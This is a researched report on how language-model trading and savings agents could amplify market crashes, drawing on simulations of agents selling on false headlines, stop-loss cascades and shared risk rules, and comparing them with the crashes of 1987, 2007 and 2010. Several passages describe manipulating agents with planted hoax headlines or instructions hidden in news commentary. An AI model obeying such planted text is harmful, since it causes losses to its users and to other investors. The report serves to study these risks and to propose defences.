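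On 6 May, such auctions might have reduced the hot-potato trading, because a firm gains nothing by buying and selling at the same price in one auction. Lower volume would then have slowed the selling program too. But the auctions would not have added any buyers. If 10,000 agents each sell a share and buyers want only 3,000 near the current price, the price for all the sellers has to fall until someone takes the other 7,000. An agent that expects a lower price in the next auction also still has reason to sell in this one. At ten auctions a second, there would have been about 8,000 during the fall of 6 May.

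Longer intervals would give slower buyers more time, and a five-minute halt that ends in an auction is in effect one very long interval. But in August 2007 buyers needed days, which is longer than any interval practical for normal trading. Khandani and Lo calculate that someone who bought the fallen shares and shorted the risen ones on 8 August, and held both positions for five days, would have made 8.2% without extra borrowing.

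Lower leverage beforehand would have helped the quant funds more. At 4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, a 1% move against a fund with $100 million of capital forces $16 million of trading instead of $64 million. With five such funds, the original 1% move grows to about 1.14% instead of 2%. But halving leverage also halves the profit in a good year, and the funds had raised their leverage because their competitors were taking the same trades.

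## Trading agents that read the same false headline

The programs that sold in 2007 and 2010 reacted to prices, trading volumes and losses. A language-model agent can also read the news, so a false headline can make many agents sell before the price moves. Brokers have begun to offer such agents to the public.

### Who uses trading agents now

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading system. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, according to Robinhood (2026). The company then announced agents built into its app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that all of its roughly 29 million customers were due to get them, with a choice of two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. One of the three, GPT-6 Luna, is free until the end of the year, so many customers will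 probably choose it.

Robinhood also offers the agents data feeds, including one that looks for shares that are going viral on social media. It plans to add standing instructions called Loops, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold. Many agents could therefore use the same model and the same information at the same time. But customers have to approve every trade unless they turn that setting off, and they look at their phones at different times, which could spread the trades out.

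The sums are still small. On an October earnings call, Robinhood's chief executive said that agents' accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript. That is less than a thousandth of the customer assets on the platform, and about $1,700 per account if the number of accounts hadn't grown since September. Robinhood also says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts calls these uses transactions, but they may include looking up share prices, so agents probably make far fewer trades.

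In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) told a central banking conference in June that professional trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

### How three models reacted to the news

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested what such agents might do together. They first tested three small, fast models individually: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 snapshots of a market in which it managed 300 shares, and replied to each with an order to buy, sell or hold.

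The snapshots covered every combination of three companies (Microsoft, JPMorgan and Exxon Mobil), nine recent price changes from −6% to +6%, and two positions (one just bought and one 3% below its purchase price). Half the snapshots included a headline, an unsourced report that the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered every snapshot three times.

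DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale covered all 300 shares. Without the headline, the models behaved quite differently from one another. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just bought the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

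Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. A fake press release in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, and a tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 briefly wiped out $136 billion. The other two were a fake Eli Lilly tweet in 2022 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023.

| Share of decisions to sell | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
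|---|---|---|---|
| SEC investigation (invented for the test) | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually replied that the tweet and the Pentagon report needed confirmation. But it sold in response to the SEC report, which named no source, so its caution seems to depend more on the kind of story than on its sourcing.

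Gemini recognised the Associated Press hoax only in its original wording. It sold 28% of the time when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and often explained that this was the 2013 hack. When Wang and Saxena changed the name to "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Remembering old hoaxes therefore gives a model little protection against new ones.

### A few hundred sellers in a simulated market

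Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one share, with a true value of $100. *Value traders* together buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and they sell when it is above $100. Each share sold lowers the price by 0.04 cents at first, and by up to five times as much when prices have been volatile during the past minute.

Each agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, which is how long a popular open-source trading agent took to make one. The agents' decisions are staggered, and they buy, sell or hold with the probabilities measured in the snapshots. The false SEC report reaches 14 out of 15 agents. Wang and Saxena count a flash crash if the price falls at least 5% below the true value. They ran every setting 50 times.

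| DeepSeek agents | Shares they hold | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 | 2% |
| 150 | 45,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 60,000 | 92% |
| 300 | 90,000 | 100% |
| 400 | 120,000 | 100% |

The other two models came within 8 percentage points of these rates. With 400 agents, the price fell an average of about 9.6% at its lowest point. In one of these runs, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, until the first orders arrived, then dropped to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

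With 400 agents, users ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares, because the agents sold near the lowest price. Somebody who had shorted the stock before planting the headline would have made money without hacking any of the agents.

Wang and Saxena checked the result by letting Luna make new decisions during the ten minutes after the headline, based on prices that the simulated sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 runs with 400, as it had with the fixed probabilities.

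### Why the timing and size of orders matter so much

When a single program sold 120,000 shares in the same market over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. But 200 agents with half as many shares in total nearly always caused a crash.

Part of the explanation is speed. If someone sells steadily at *s* shares a second, the price falls until the value traders are buying just as fast, which happens when

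80 × (100 − price) = s

The program sold 200 shares a second, so the price should settle $2.50 below the true value, close to what the simulation found. If all the agents react, they sell 60,000 shares within one 240-second cycle, or 250 a second, which would lower the price by about $3. Spread over an hour, the same sales would come to 17 shares a second and lower the price by about 20 cents.

The crash also depends on the size of each order. An agent sells all 300 shares at once, which lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. Some of these orders arrive by chance within a few seconds of one another, before the value traders can respond. This makes the price more volatile, so each of the next orders moves it further.

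Two variations support this explanation. The market never crashed with 200 agents when Wang and Saxena kept the price impact constant, or when each agent split its sale into four equal orders over one cycle. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time despite the splitting.

### Falls that start without a headline

Agents can also deepen a price fall by reacting to the price alone. When the program sold its 120,000 shares with no false news, 300 DeepSeek agents turned the 2.6% fall into a flash crash in 94% of runs. They sold because their positions had begun to lose money, and their sales caused other agents' positions to lose money too.

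Wang and Saxena also simulated a much faster sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowered the price by 9.2% on its own, about as much as in May 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 17.3%. When the agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, it fell by 35.9%, since they joined the selling sooner.

Luna's agents added nothing to either fall because Luna never sold on price alone. The evidence about Gemini is weak. In the sale of 120,000 shares, 800 Gemini agents caused a crash in 92% of runs, but the rate ranged from 0% to 100% when Wang and Saxena redrew Gemini's few answers at random to test how much the result depended on luck.

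### Making the agents less alike

Several changes made the agents less alike or spread out their orders. The table shows how often the false headline caused a crash with each change. All the agents used DeepSeek except where the models are mixed.

| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 92% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% |
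| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Five investor personas | 4% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |

Giving the agents different cycles worked best, since some then sold within a minute or two and others much later. But 600 agents with different cycles still crashed the market in 97% of runs. Deepening the market had a similar effect. When Wang and Saxena made it two, five or ten times deeper, it took roughly two, five or ten times as many agents to cause a crash.

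Mixing the models barely reduced the price fall after the headline, because all three sold on it. Mixing helped more when the fall came from outside. In the May 2010 scenario, the price fell by 12.8% with the mixture instead of 17.3% with DeepSeek alone, because a third of the agents in the mixture ran on Luna and ignored the price.

The personas told each agent that its user was a buy-and-hold saver, momentum trader, value investor, cautious retiree or day trader. Under DeepSeek, the savers and value investors kept their shares, which cut the proportion of decisions to sell from 100% to 67%. Two hundred such agents have about the same effect as 134 that all sell, which the market can usually absorb, but 400 have the effect of 268. The personas also added momentum traders, who sell when prices fall, so 400 Luna agents, which had been harmless without a headline, now turned the ten-minute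 sale into a crash every time.

### Checks, halts and limits outside the model

The other remedies work regardless of how the agents reason. A *source check* lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. A *fast halt* freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls unusually far within a minute. A *hard loss limit* stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, which is $900 for 300 shares at $100. Wang and Saxena combined this limit with a cap of 300 shares per agent. Ordinary software enforces the halt and the limit, so they work even if the language model is slow or is working from false information.

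| Average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents | False headline | Ten-minute sale | May 2010 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents with no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

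The source check works perfectly against the headline because Wang and Saxena assumed that no second source would repeat it, but real outlets copy one another. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs, about as often as with 200 agents and no check. The check also has to examine the claim as well as the publisher, since the real hoaxes came through channels such as a press-release service and a hacked news account.

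The fast halt was the best single remedy, but two or three ordinary sales close together may be enough to trigger it. In an hour with no shock, 400 Gemini agents triggered it 2.4 times on average, which would freeze their orders for 24 minutes. DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times. Raising the threshold reduced these false alarms, and the halt and the loss limit together still prevented most of the damage.

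### Why a loss limit should stop trading and not sell

Many investors already use stop-loss orders, but in the simulation these usually led to crashes. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard loss limit with an order to sell at a 3% loss, the share price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks.

Suppose 400 agents all bought at $100, so each has to sell at $97. When the price reaches $97, they sell a total of 120,000 shares almost at once. Even at the calm-market price impact of 0.04 cents per share sold, that lowers the price by $48. If they had bought at slightly different prices, the first sales would lower the price to the next agents' limits, and those agents' sales would trigger others. The funds of August 2007 faced the same problem when losses forced them to sell.

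An agent that stops trading doesn't add to the fall. Its user still owns the shares, which helps if the headline was false and the price recovers. Wang and Saxena also tested true news that lowered the share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their users did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the fast halt and the hard loss limit, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

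But each user may prefer a stop-loss. If the share is really worth $92 and every other agent has stopped trading, an agent that sells at $97 saves its user $5 a share. Users are therefore unlikely to choose the safer rule unless the broker applies it to everybody.

Regulators already require similar controls for older trading programs. An SEC rule requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and EU rules require a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Such controls are meant to prevent losses like Knight Capital's in August 2012. The trading firm accidentally reactivated old code, which sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

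Wang and Saxena found no comparable protection in published designs for language-model traders. None of the 15 designs they reviewed describes a halt that works without waiting for the model, and none of the seven with published code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes, so a broker may add its own controls. Robinhood lets users limit how much an agent can trade at a time. Such limits protect the user and may break up large orders, but they apply to each account separately and don't cap what thousands of accounts sell together.

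### Why the exchange's pause never started

Wang and Saxena also added Limit Up-Limit Down, the US trading pause for individual shares. The pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents.

The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the limit falls along with the price. Suppose the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The average is then $96.80, and the lowest permitted price is 5% below that, or $91.96, so trading continues. The limit made the fall slightly shallower, but the price didn't stay at the limit long enough to start a pause.

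In the May 2010 scenario, trading paused twice per run on average, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the price fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. The pauses helped, since the price fell by 17.3% without them, but a rule designed for sudden jumps is a poor defence against agents that all take a few minutes to respond.

### When agreement improves the price

Selling together isn't always a mistake. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset whose true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and dropped to $90 after two thirds. They gave each agent a roughly accurate estimate of this value, and gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with agents that all ran on one model.

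The average gap between the price and the true value shrank as the number of agents grew. When every trader was an agent, the gap averaged $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. In this market, acting alike and trading aggressively both brought the price closer to the true value.

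Ross and colleagues then added eight comments to what every agent read in each round. When the comments were mixed, the agents still made the price more accurate. When all eight said that the estimate was 25–30% too high, the pricing error grew with the share of agents in the market and reached five to seven times the error of a market with only random traders.

The agents often traded in the wrong direction. Suppose an asset's true value is $120 and its price is $100, so an agent should buy. An agent that believes the $120 estimate is 25–30% too high will value the asset at about $92 to $96 and sell instead. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for the Gemini model used in this test. When the comments were mixed, all of the orders moved the price towards the true value.

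The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow instructions hidden in their news. That is a real danger, but slightly different from believing a false report. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the large overall effect.

The two simulations also differ in how long the pricing error lasts. In Wang and Saxena's market, value traders always know that the share is worth $100, so the price recovers within minutes. When every trader in Ross and colleagues' market reads the false commentary, nobody corrects the price, and the error can last as long as the commentary does.

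### How much the simulations say about real markets

Each market has one asset, and the researchers chose how strongly its price would react to a sale. In Wang and Saxena's market, selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. They compare this reaction to that of a thinly traded stock, so a few hundred agents would not move Microsoft's share price as much, even though the snapshots used Microsoft's name.

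They also note that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times deeper, would be only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. This comparison makes the danger look closer than it is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock. Together, 1,500 of them hold $45 million, almost a fifth of the money in Robinhood's agent accounts in October. Even matching the holdings of the 200 agents that crashed the basic market would take about 3,600 average accounts, all holding only that stock.

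The agents are also simplified. They see one snapshot and reply with one order, whereas a real agent might search for other reports before selling. Many users will still approve trades by hand, which would spread the orders over hours. But if thousands of Loops check the news at the same time every morning, the orders could arrive in much less than four minutes.

The most optimistic assumption may be that the value traders never doubt the share is worth $100 and never run out of money. Real buyers who saw the same headline might wait until somebody denied it, and the price would then fall further and stay down longer. This is most likely when few people are trading, which could include weekends, when Robinhood plans to let customers trade some shares.

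### What regulators are doing

In the June speech, Breeden warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis. She asked whether markets need market-wide safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would be useful as a last resort, but controls at the broker could act much earlier. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents crashed a single share within minutes.

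Breeden also suggested that agents could have public policy goals built into their objectives. An agent might, for example, give some weight to market stability. This would raise the same conflict as the stop-loss, since the agent would sometimes have to hold a falling share for the good of other investors.

The Bank of England is studying these questions with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. According to the project's poster, the researchers will compare these agents with ones that follow fixed rules, look for what makes the language-model agents act alike, and test ways to change their behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026.

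In June 2026, US Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, sent SEC chair Paul Atkins 13 questions about AI trading agents. Their letter asked about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" among agents at registered brokers, and requested answers by 31 July. Wang and Saxena mention the letter but no reply.

It is also unclear who would be liable if many agents sold on a false report. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that acting on its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. But unlike a friend, the broker places the order, and it can see when thousands of its customers' agents are trying to sell the same share.

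## Agents that manage savings for many clients

An agent that manages a client's savings decides which shares to buy and how much of the money to hold in shares. If thousands of such agents reduce their clients' shareholdings on the same day, prices can fall across the whole stock market. The agents might do this because they run on the same few models and reach the same conclusion, or because they follow the same rule for limiting losses, as many large US investors did without AI in October 1987. These two causes need different remedies.

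### The selling formula of October 1987

*Portfolio insurance* was a strategy that specialist firms ran for pension funds in the 1980s. A computer model calculated how much the fund should hold in shares, with more as prices rose and less as they fell. In a simple version, the fund holds shares worth four times the gap between its total value and a floor that it doesn't want to fall below. With $100 million and a floor of $80 million, it holds $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $92 million and its shares $72 million. The gap is now $12 million, and four times that is $48 million, so the fund has to sell $24 million of its shares.

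The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) found that the models in use were about this aggressive, typically requiring sales of more than 20% of the portfolio after a 10% fall. The strategy covered between $60 billion and $90 billion.

The fall began with ordinary news of a larger trade deficit than expected and a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday 16 October the market was down about 10%, so the formulas required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

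On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of the trading in those futures excluding market makers. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares in New York, where total sales were just under $21 billion. These sales were still a small fraction of the amount their formulas prescribed.

Other traders knew roughly how the formulas worked and could see that the insurers had fallen behind. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. The strategy had also helped push prices up beforehand, because pension funds that felt insured had bought more shares.

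The futures regulator questioned whether the formulas had caused a downward spiral. Its final report, CFTC (1988), objected that the theory relied on assumptions that might not match how people actually traded. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, which draws on the regulator's data, put portfolio insurance at only 12–24% of futures sales. Much of the gap between this and the task force's 40% is probably because the two treated market makers differently. Portfolio insurers sold 34,500 of the 162,000 contracts traded that Monday, or 21%. Prices in London had fallen by 10% before New York opened, so the formulas were probably not the only cause of the crash.

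### How an opinion becomes a trade

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage savings for many clients. The market contains cash and the shares of 20 large US companies, whose underlying returns come from real trading days between 1990 and 2022. The agents' orders push prices away from the path these returns would produce. Each simulated day has five steps.

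1. *View.* Each agent estimates how well each share will do. Part of the estimate is common to all AI models, part is specific to the provider's model and part reflects the client's circumstances. The agent also expects recent trends to continue, because earlier research found that language models do this about three times as strongly as people.
2. *Allocation.* Each client has a long-term target of between 30% and 90% in shares. Around that target, the agent moves money towards the shares it likes. It updates this plan only when the client talks to it, which has a 10% chance of happening after a flat day, 25% after a typical market move and 55% after a move three times as large.
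3. *Risk check.* Every agent checks every day whether its risk rule requires it to sell, even if the client hasn't been in touch.
4. *Execution.* The agent makes all its trades the same day.
5. *Feedback.* The agents' combined orders move prices, and the new prices enter the next day's views and risk checks. Price impact follows a square-root law, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

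The simulated agents are simple programs, not language models. Kohli took the correlation between providers' models from the trading tests by Ross and colleagues.

### Two rules that sell after a fall

Half of Kohli's agents use a *volatility target*, which limits how widely a client's portfolio may swing. Suppose a client has 60% in shares and a volatility limit of 12% a year, and the market's volatility is 16%. The portfolio's volatility is 0.6 × 16%, or 9.6%, so the agent does nothing. Then the market drops 5% in a day. Kohli's risk model gives the latest day a weight of 6%, so the drop raises measured market volatility to about 25% and the portfolio's to about 15%. To get back to 12%, the agent cuts shares from 60% of the portfolio to about 48%.

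Kohli sets each client's limit in proportion to the client's long-term target for shares. A cautious client with 30% in shares has a limit of 6%, and a bold one with 90% has a limit of 18%. But both limits correspond to a market volatility of about 20%, so the two clients' agents start selling at nearly the same moment even though the clients have different tolerances for risk.

Under the second rule, a *drawdown cut*, an agent halves a client's shareholdings once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. In the simulation, 30% of agents follow this rule. If a client has $75,000 in shares and $25,000 in cash, a 20% fall in shares brings the total to $85,000. Any further fall makes the agent sell about $30,000 of the remaining $60,000 in shares. The agent buys shares back once the portfolio has recovered half of the 15% loss.

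Here the clients' different holdings do spread out the selling. A client with 90% in shares reaches the 15% loss limit after the market falls about 17%, one with 60% after a 25% fall, and one with 30% after a 50% fall.

### About two independent deciders

Kohli applies the formula for the effective number of independent deciders to the agents' views. For a very large population, this number is 1/r, where r is the average correlation between the views of two clients' agents. That correlation depends on three quantities.

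The *provider concentration* H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider, and equals the sum of the squared market shares. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use, which gives an H of 0.66. The *cross-model share* c, the part of a model's view that all providers' models share, is 0.48. The *personal share* h, the part of the view that comes from the individual client, is 0.4.

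Two agents on the same provider share everything except the personal part, so their correlation is 1 − h. Two agents on different providers share only the part common to all models, so theirs is (1 − h)c. Weighting the two cases by H and 1 − H gives

r = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

With Kohli's numbers, the effective number of independent deciders is

1/[0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66)] = about 2.0

The average view of a million clients would therefore vary as much as the average view of two people who formed their views independently. If the clients were spread evenly over an unlimited number of providers, H would be zero, but the equivalent number of independent people would rise only to about 3.5. Personal circumstances have more effect. If they made up 80% of each view instead of 40%, the number would be about 6 even at today's concentration.

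The three inputs are not equally reliable. The 0.66 describes chatbot use in general, not financial advice. Spending by companies that build on AI models is less concentrated, and its H of about 0.28 would give 2.7 deciders. The 0.48 comes from a small panel of models, and the 0.4 is an assumption.

### Why rules move the market and views move single shares

With only two independent deciders, more concentrated providers might be expected to cause larger market crashes. In Kohli's simulation they didn't.

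Kohli measures the *tail loss*, the five-day market fall caused by the agents that is exceeded only 1% of the time. The tail loss rose from 0.62% when agents held 1% of all shares to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. But it was nearly the same with a single provider as when every client's view was independent, and if anything slightly lower.

Most investment views compare one share with another. Suppose 1,000 agents decide that technology companies will do better than banks, and each moves $1,000 from bank shares to technology shares. Technology shares receive $1 million of extra buying and bank shares $1 million of extra selling, so prices move, but the market as a whole has no net selling. If a risk rule instead requires each agent to sell $1,000 of shares for cash, the market has $1 million of net selling.

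Kohli tested this by letting agents act more boldly on their views. Typical large moves in single shares grew from 3.9% to 4.85%, while the tail loss for the whole market stayed about the same.

How fast the agents act also matters. Kohli compared them with a traditional *robo-adviser*, an automated service that invests savings by fixed rules. It used the same views and risk rules but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. The AI agents' tail losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the robo-adviser's. An observer might not notice the danger on ordinary days, because the market's overall volatility was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

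### Where provider concentration still matters

Provider concentration matters much more when one provider's model goes wrong. Kohli made the agents of a single provider too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might. The market fell by an extra 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

When the same pessimism reached every provider, as the false headline did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, the market fell by about 1.2% whether there were a few unequal providers or ten equal ones.

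This test also shows a limit of Kohli's main result. A shared view can move the whole market if it is about the whole market. An agent that tells every client to move to cash before a recession does the same thing as a risk rule. Kohli assumed that most views compare individual shares, and didn't measure how often language models judge all shares the same way.

### Varied settings, slower selling and a cap

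Kohli then tried several changes in a market where agents held 5% of all shares. Each simulation used the same clients and underlying returns as the original, so the differences in results come mainly from the change.

| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no measurable change |
| Personal share of views raised from 40% to 80% | +6% |
| Large random noise added to each agent's view | +12% |
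| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% |
| Trades spread over 10 days | −36% |
| Varied risk settings | −52% |
| Cap on the agents' combined trading | −35% |
| 5-day trades, varied settings and cap together | −63% |

*Varied risk settings* means agents use different volatility limits, loss thresholds and lengths of memory when they measure risk. The cap takes effect when the agents' combined trading passes 20% of a normal day's volume, and then limits that trading to 10%. When the cap was the only change, it applied on about 15% of days. With the other two changes also in place, it applied on fewer than 1% of days, because the agents rarely tried to trade so much at once.

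The combination reduced the tail loss by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions Kohli tried. It had no clear effect on clients' risk-adjusted returns.

Adding noise to the agents' views makes things worse here, although it seems similar to the random choices that help drivers spread over two roads. The independent errors largely cancel out over thousands of clients, so the shared part of the agents' views remains, while each agent keeps trading on its own errors. With the most noise, agents replaced their clients' holdings about 11 times a year instead of once, and the result was as bad for clients as losing more than 2% of their savings every year.

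The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings across agents cut the tail loss by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. The agents all respond to the same jump in volatility, so selling more slowly doesn't remove the shared trigger. When every agent used a drawdown cut, slower trading reduced the tail loss by 34%, while varying the settings made no clear difference because the clients' triggers were already spread out.

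Selling slowly may be a problem because other traders can sell first. This happened in October 1987, when portfolio insurers fell behind the sales their formulas required. If agents' trades on Monday reveal that they will keep selling until Friday, fast traders can sell ahead of them too. Kohli's simulation does not include such traders, and Kohli acknowledges that they could either worsen or soften the falls.

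Like random delays in ticket sales, slow selling gives each client a reason to want a faster agent, because an agent that sells everything on the first day gets a better price. Kohli changed the rule for all agents at once, so the results don't show how well slow selling would last if clients could choose. Varied settings may be easier to keep, because each client still has a risk limit and may never learn that another client's is slightly different.

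Supervisors could monitor this risk without knowing which model anyone uses. Kohli built an index from the agents' combined trades, market volatility and price impact, and tested it on 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings. The index explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses, while provider concentration explained none. Brokers could supply the combined trades as encrypted totals, with a little random noise added to protect individual clients.

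### Can anyone diversify away a shared model?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when many agents depend on one model, adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk of a fault in that model. Both economists work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given year. All the agents that use it then have a 1% chance of failing together, whether there are 10,000 of them or a million. Dividing 10,000 agents equally among ten such models with independent faults raises the chance that at least one model fails to almost 10%, but a typical failure affects only 1,000 agents. Nagaraj and Lee add that monitoring can't undo an irreversible action, so they want to limit dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

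Kohli also finds that adding providers can't make views fully independent, and that a fault at a dominant provider does the most damage. Kohli disagrees about how to prevent market-wide selling, finding that prevention should start with the risk rules. Nagaraj and Lee don't test that claim against market data, and they describe their own numbers as illustrative.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. In its model, AI-driven investors share errors in their forecasts, and the forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. Using the holdings of 10,957 US institutional investors from 2013 to 2024, Meng and Chen estimate that this makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

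But their theoretical market contains only one risky asset. Investors who share a gloomy forecast can't switch to another share, so their selling reduces demand for the whole market. In Kohli's market of 20 shares, sellers mostly buy other shares instead. Real agents can recommend either switching between shares or leaving shares altogether, and their effect on the whole market depends on how often they recommend leaving.

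Meng and Chen also infer from the growing similarity of institutions' holdings that about 70% of institutions use AI in the relevant way. This is indirect evidence of shared models, since holdings can become more alike for other reasons, such as the popularity of index funds.

### What savers and their robo-advisers did in March 2020

The simulation has a single author, Kohli, and depends on assumptions about adoption and behaviour. Five per cent of the US stock market is worth trillions of dollars, thousands of times what Robinhood's agent accounts held in October. Nobody has measured how many savings agents would use volatility targets or drawdown cuts. If very few did, shared rules would matter much less than in the simulation.

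The crash of early 2020 gives some evidence of how people and older automated services behave. US share prices fell by about a third in February and March, and most savers did nothing. BenefitsPRO (2020) reported that only 8% of clients at Vanguard, a large fund company, traded between 19 February and 20 March. The Center for Retirement Research's *Few 401k participants changed portfolio allocation when market tanked* (2021) describes a study of 635,116 people with workplace retirement accounts, of whom 5.6% changed how their money was invested in the first quarter of 2020.

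Several US robo-advisers also made very few trades after the first week of falls, and most of the large ones emailed clients to keep them calm, according to InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off*. But client liquidations at one provider, SoFi, ran at about double the normal rate, according to InvestmentNews' *Robo-advisers gain new, younger clients amid market turmoil*, though robo-advisers were also gaining new customers.

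Other robo-advisers did reduce risk automatically. Evergreen's *Aktive Risikomanagement-Ansätze digitaler Vermögensverwalter im Vergleich* (2023) shows that the German robo-adviser's own fund went from more than 80% in shares to almost 20% in quick steps as the crash began. Liu, Yang and Wen (2023), in *Judge me on my losers*, compared similar investors on one online platform. The platform's robo-adviser moved money into less risky funds, while people who invested for themselves kept the same level of risk.

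An investor on the Taiwanese platform with an average portfolio of about $43,000 lost roughly $1,600 less with the robo-adviser over the four weeks after 24 February, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024). Rules for selling early are likely to spread because each client does better with them. However, the study covers too small a part of the market to show what happens when a large share of investors sell early at the same time.

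Professional funds had already adopted similar rules on a larger scale. In *Volatility-targeting strategies and the market sell-off*, a study for the European Central Bank, Vassallo, Hermans and Kostka (2020) cite an estimate of up to $2 trillion in strategies that depend on volatility. They calculate that a typical fund using one of these strategies, borrowing to invest when markets are calm, would have had to sell assets worth almost 225% of its capital in March 2020. They think these funds probably added to the fall in markets, but couldn't say by how much because nobody knew the funds' exact size or rules.

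Kohli replayed the returns of that period with AI agents added. If they had held 10% of the market, the fall of about 40% in the 20 shares would have been 8.6 percentage points deeper. With the three remedies, the extra fall was 2.5 points, though the simulations varied so much that the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as large. In a replay of the slower crash of 2008, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the lowest point was slightly higher than without them.

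A shared rule can also steady the market if it makes agents buy when prices fall. Collins, an economist at the Investment Company Institute, a trade body for funds, points out that investors who keep fixed proportions of shares and bonds do this. Suppose a client has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and shares drop by 20%. The shares are now worth $48,000 and the whole portfolio $88,000. To bring shares back to 60% of the portfolio, or $52,800, the agent buys $4,800 of them. A million agents with this rule would buy shares on the same day that a million agents with volatility targets sold them.

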